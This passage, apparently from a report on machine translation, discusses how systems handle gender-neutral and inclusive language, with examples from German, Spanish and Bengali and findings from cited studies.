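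*Building Bridges* (Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher, 2024) found the same scarcity in output. When systems translated individual English nouns into German, 93% to 96% of the results were masculine and at most 2% were gender-neutral or inclusive. German has more neutral forms in the plural, such as "Praktizierende" for "practitioners", and GPT-3.5 and DeepL used them for about 15% of plural nouns in longer passages. Inclusive forms made up only about 1%.

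English singular "they" is common by comparison, but systems can wrongly translate it as a plural, as ChatGPT did when translating into Bengali. In languages with grammatical gender, gender-neutral pronouns also require changes to other words. A Spanish speaker might write "Elle es une buene amigue" for "They are a good friend", with new endings on the article, adjective and noun. The Spanish language academy has rejected such forms for official use, which helps keep them out of the edited text that systems are trained on.

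Showing two translations doesn't solve this problem, because a person who uses neither "he" nor "she" gets two wrong versions instead of one. Neutral wording can help, but it leaves the person's gender unstated rather than using the forms they prefer.

Nobody appears to have measured how much extra time non-binary users spend correcting translations. Savoldi and colleagues left inclusive forms out of their experiment because they are not standardized and participants would have differed in how well they knew them. Their literature review did find five surveys of people's views and experiences, including what kinds of translation they want, and all five covered non-binary language.
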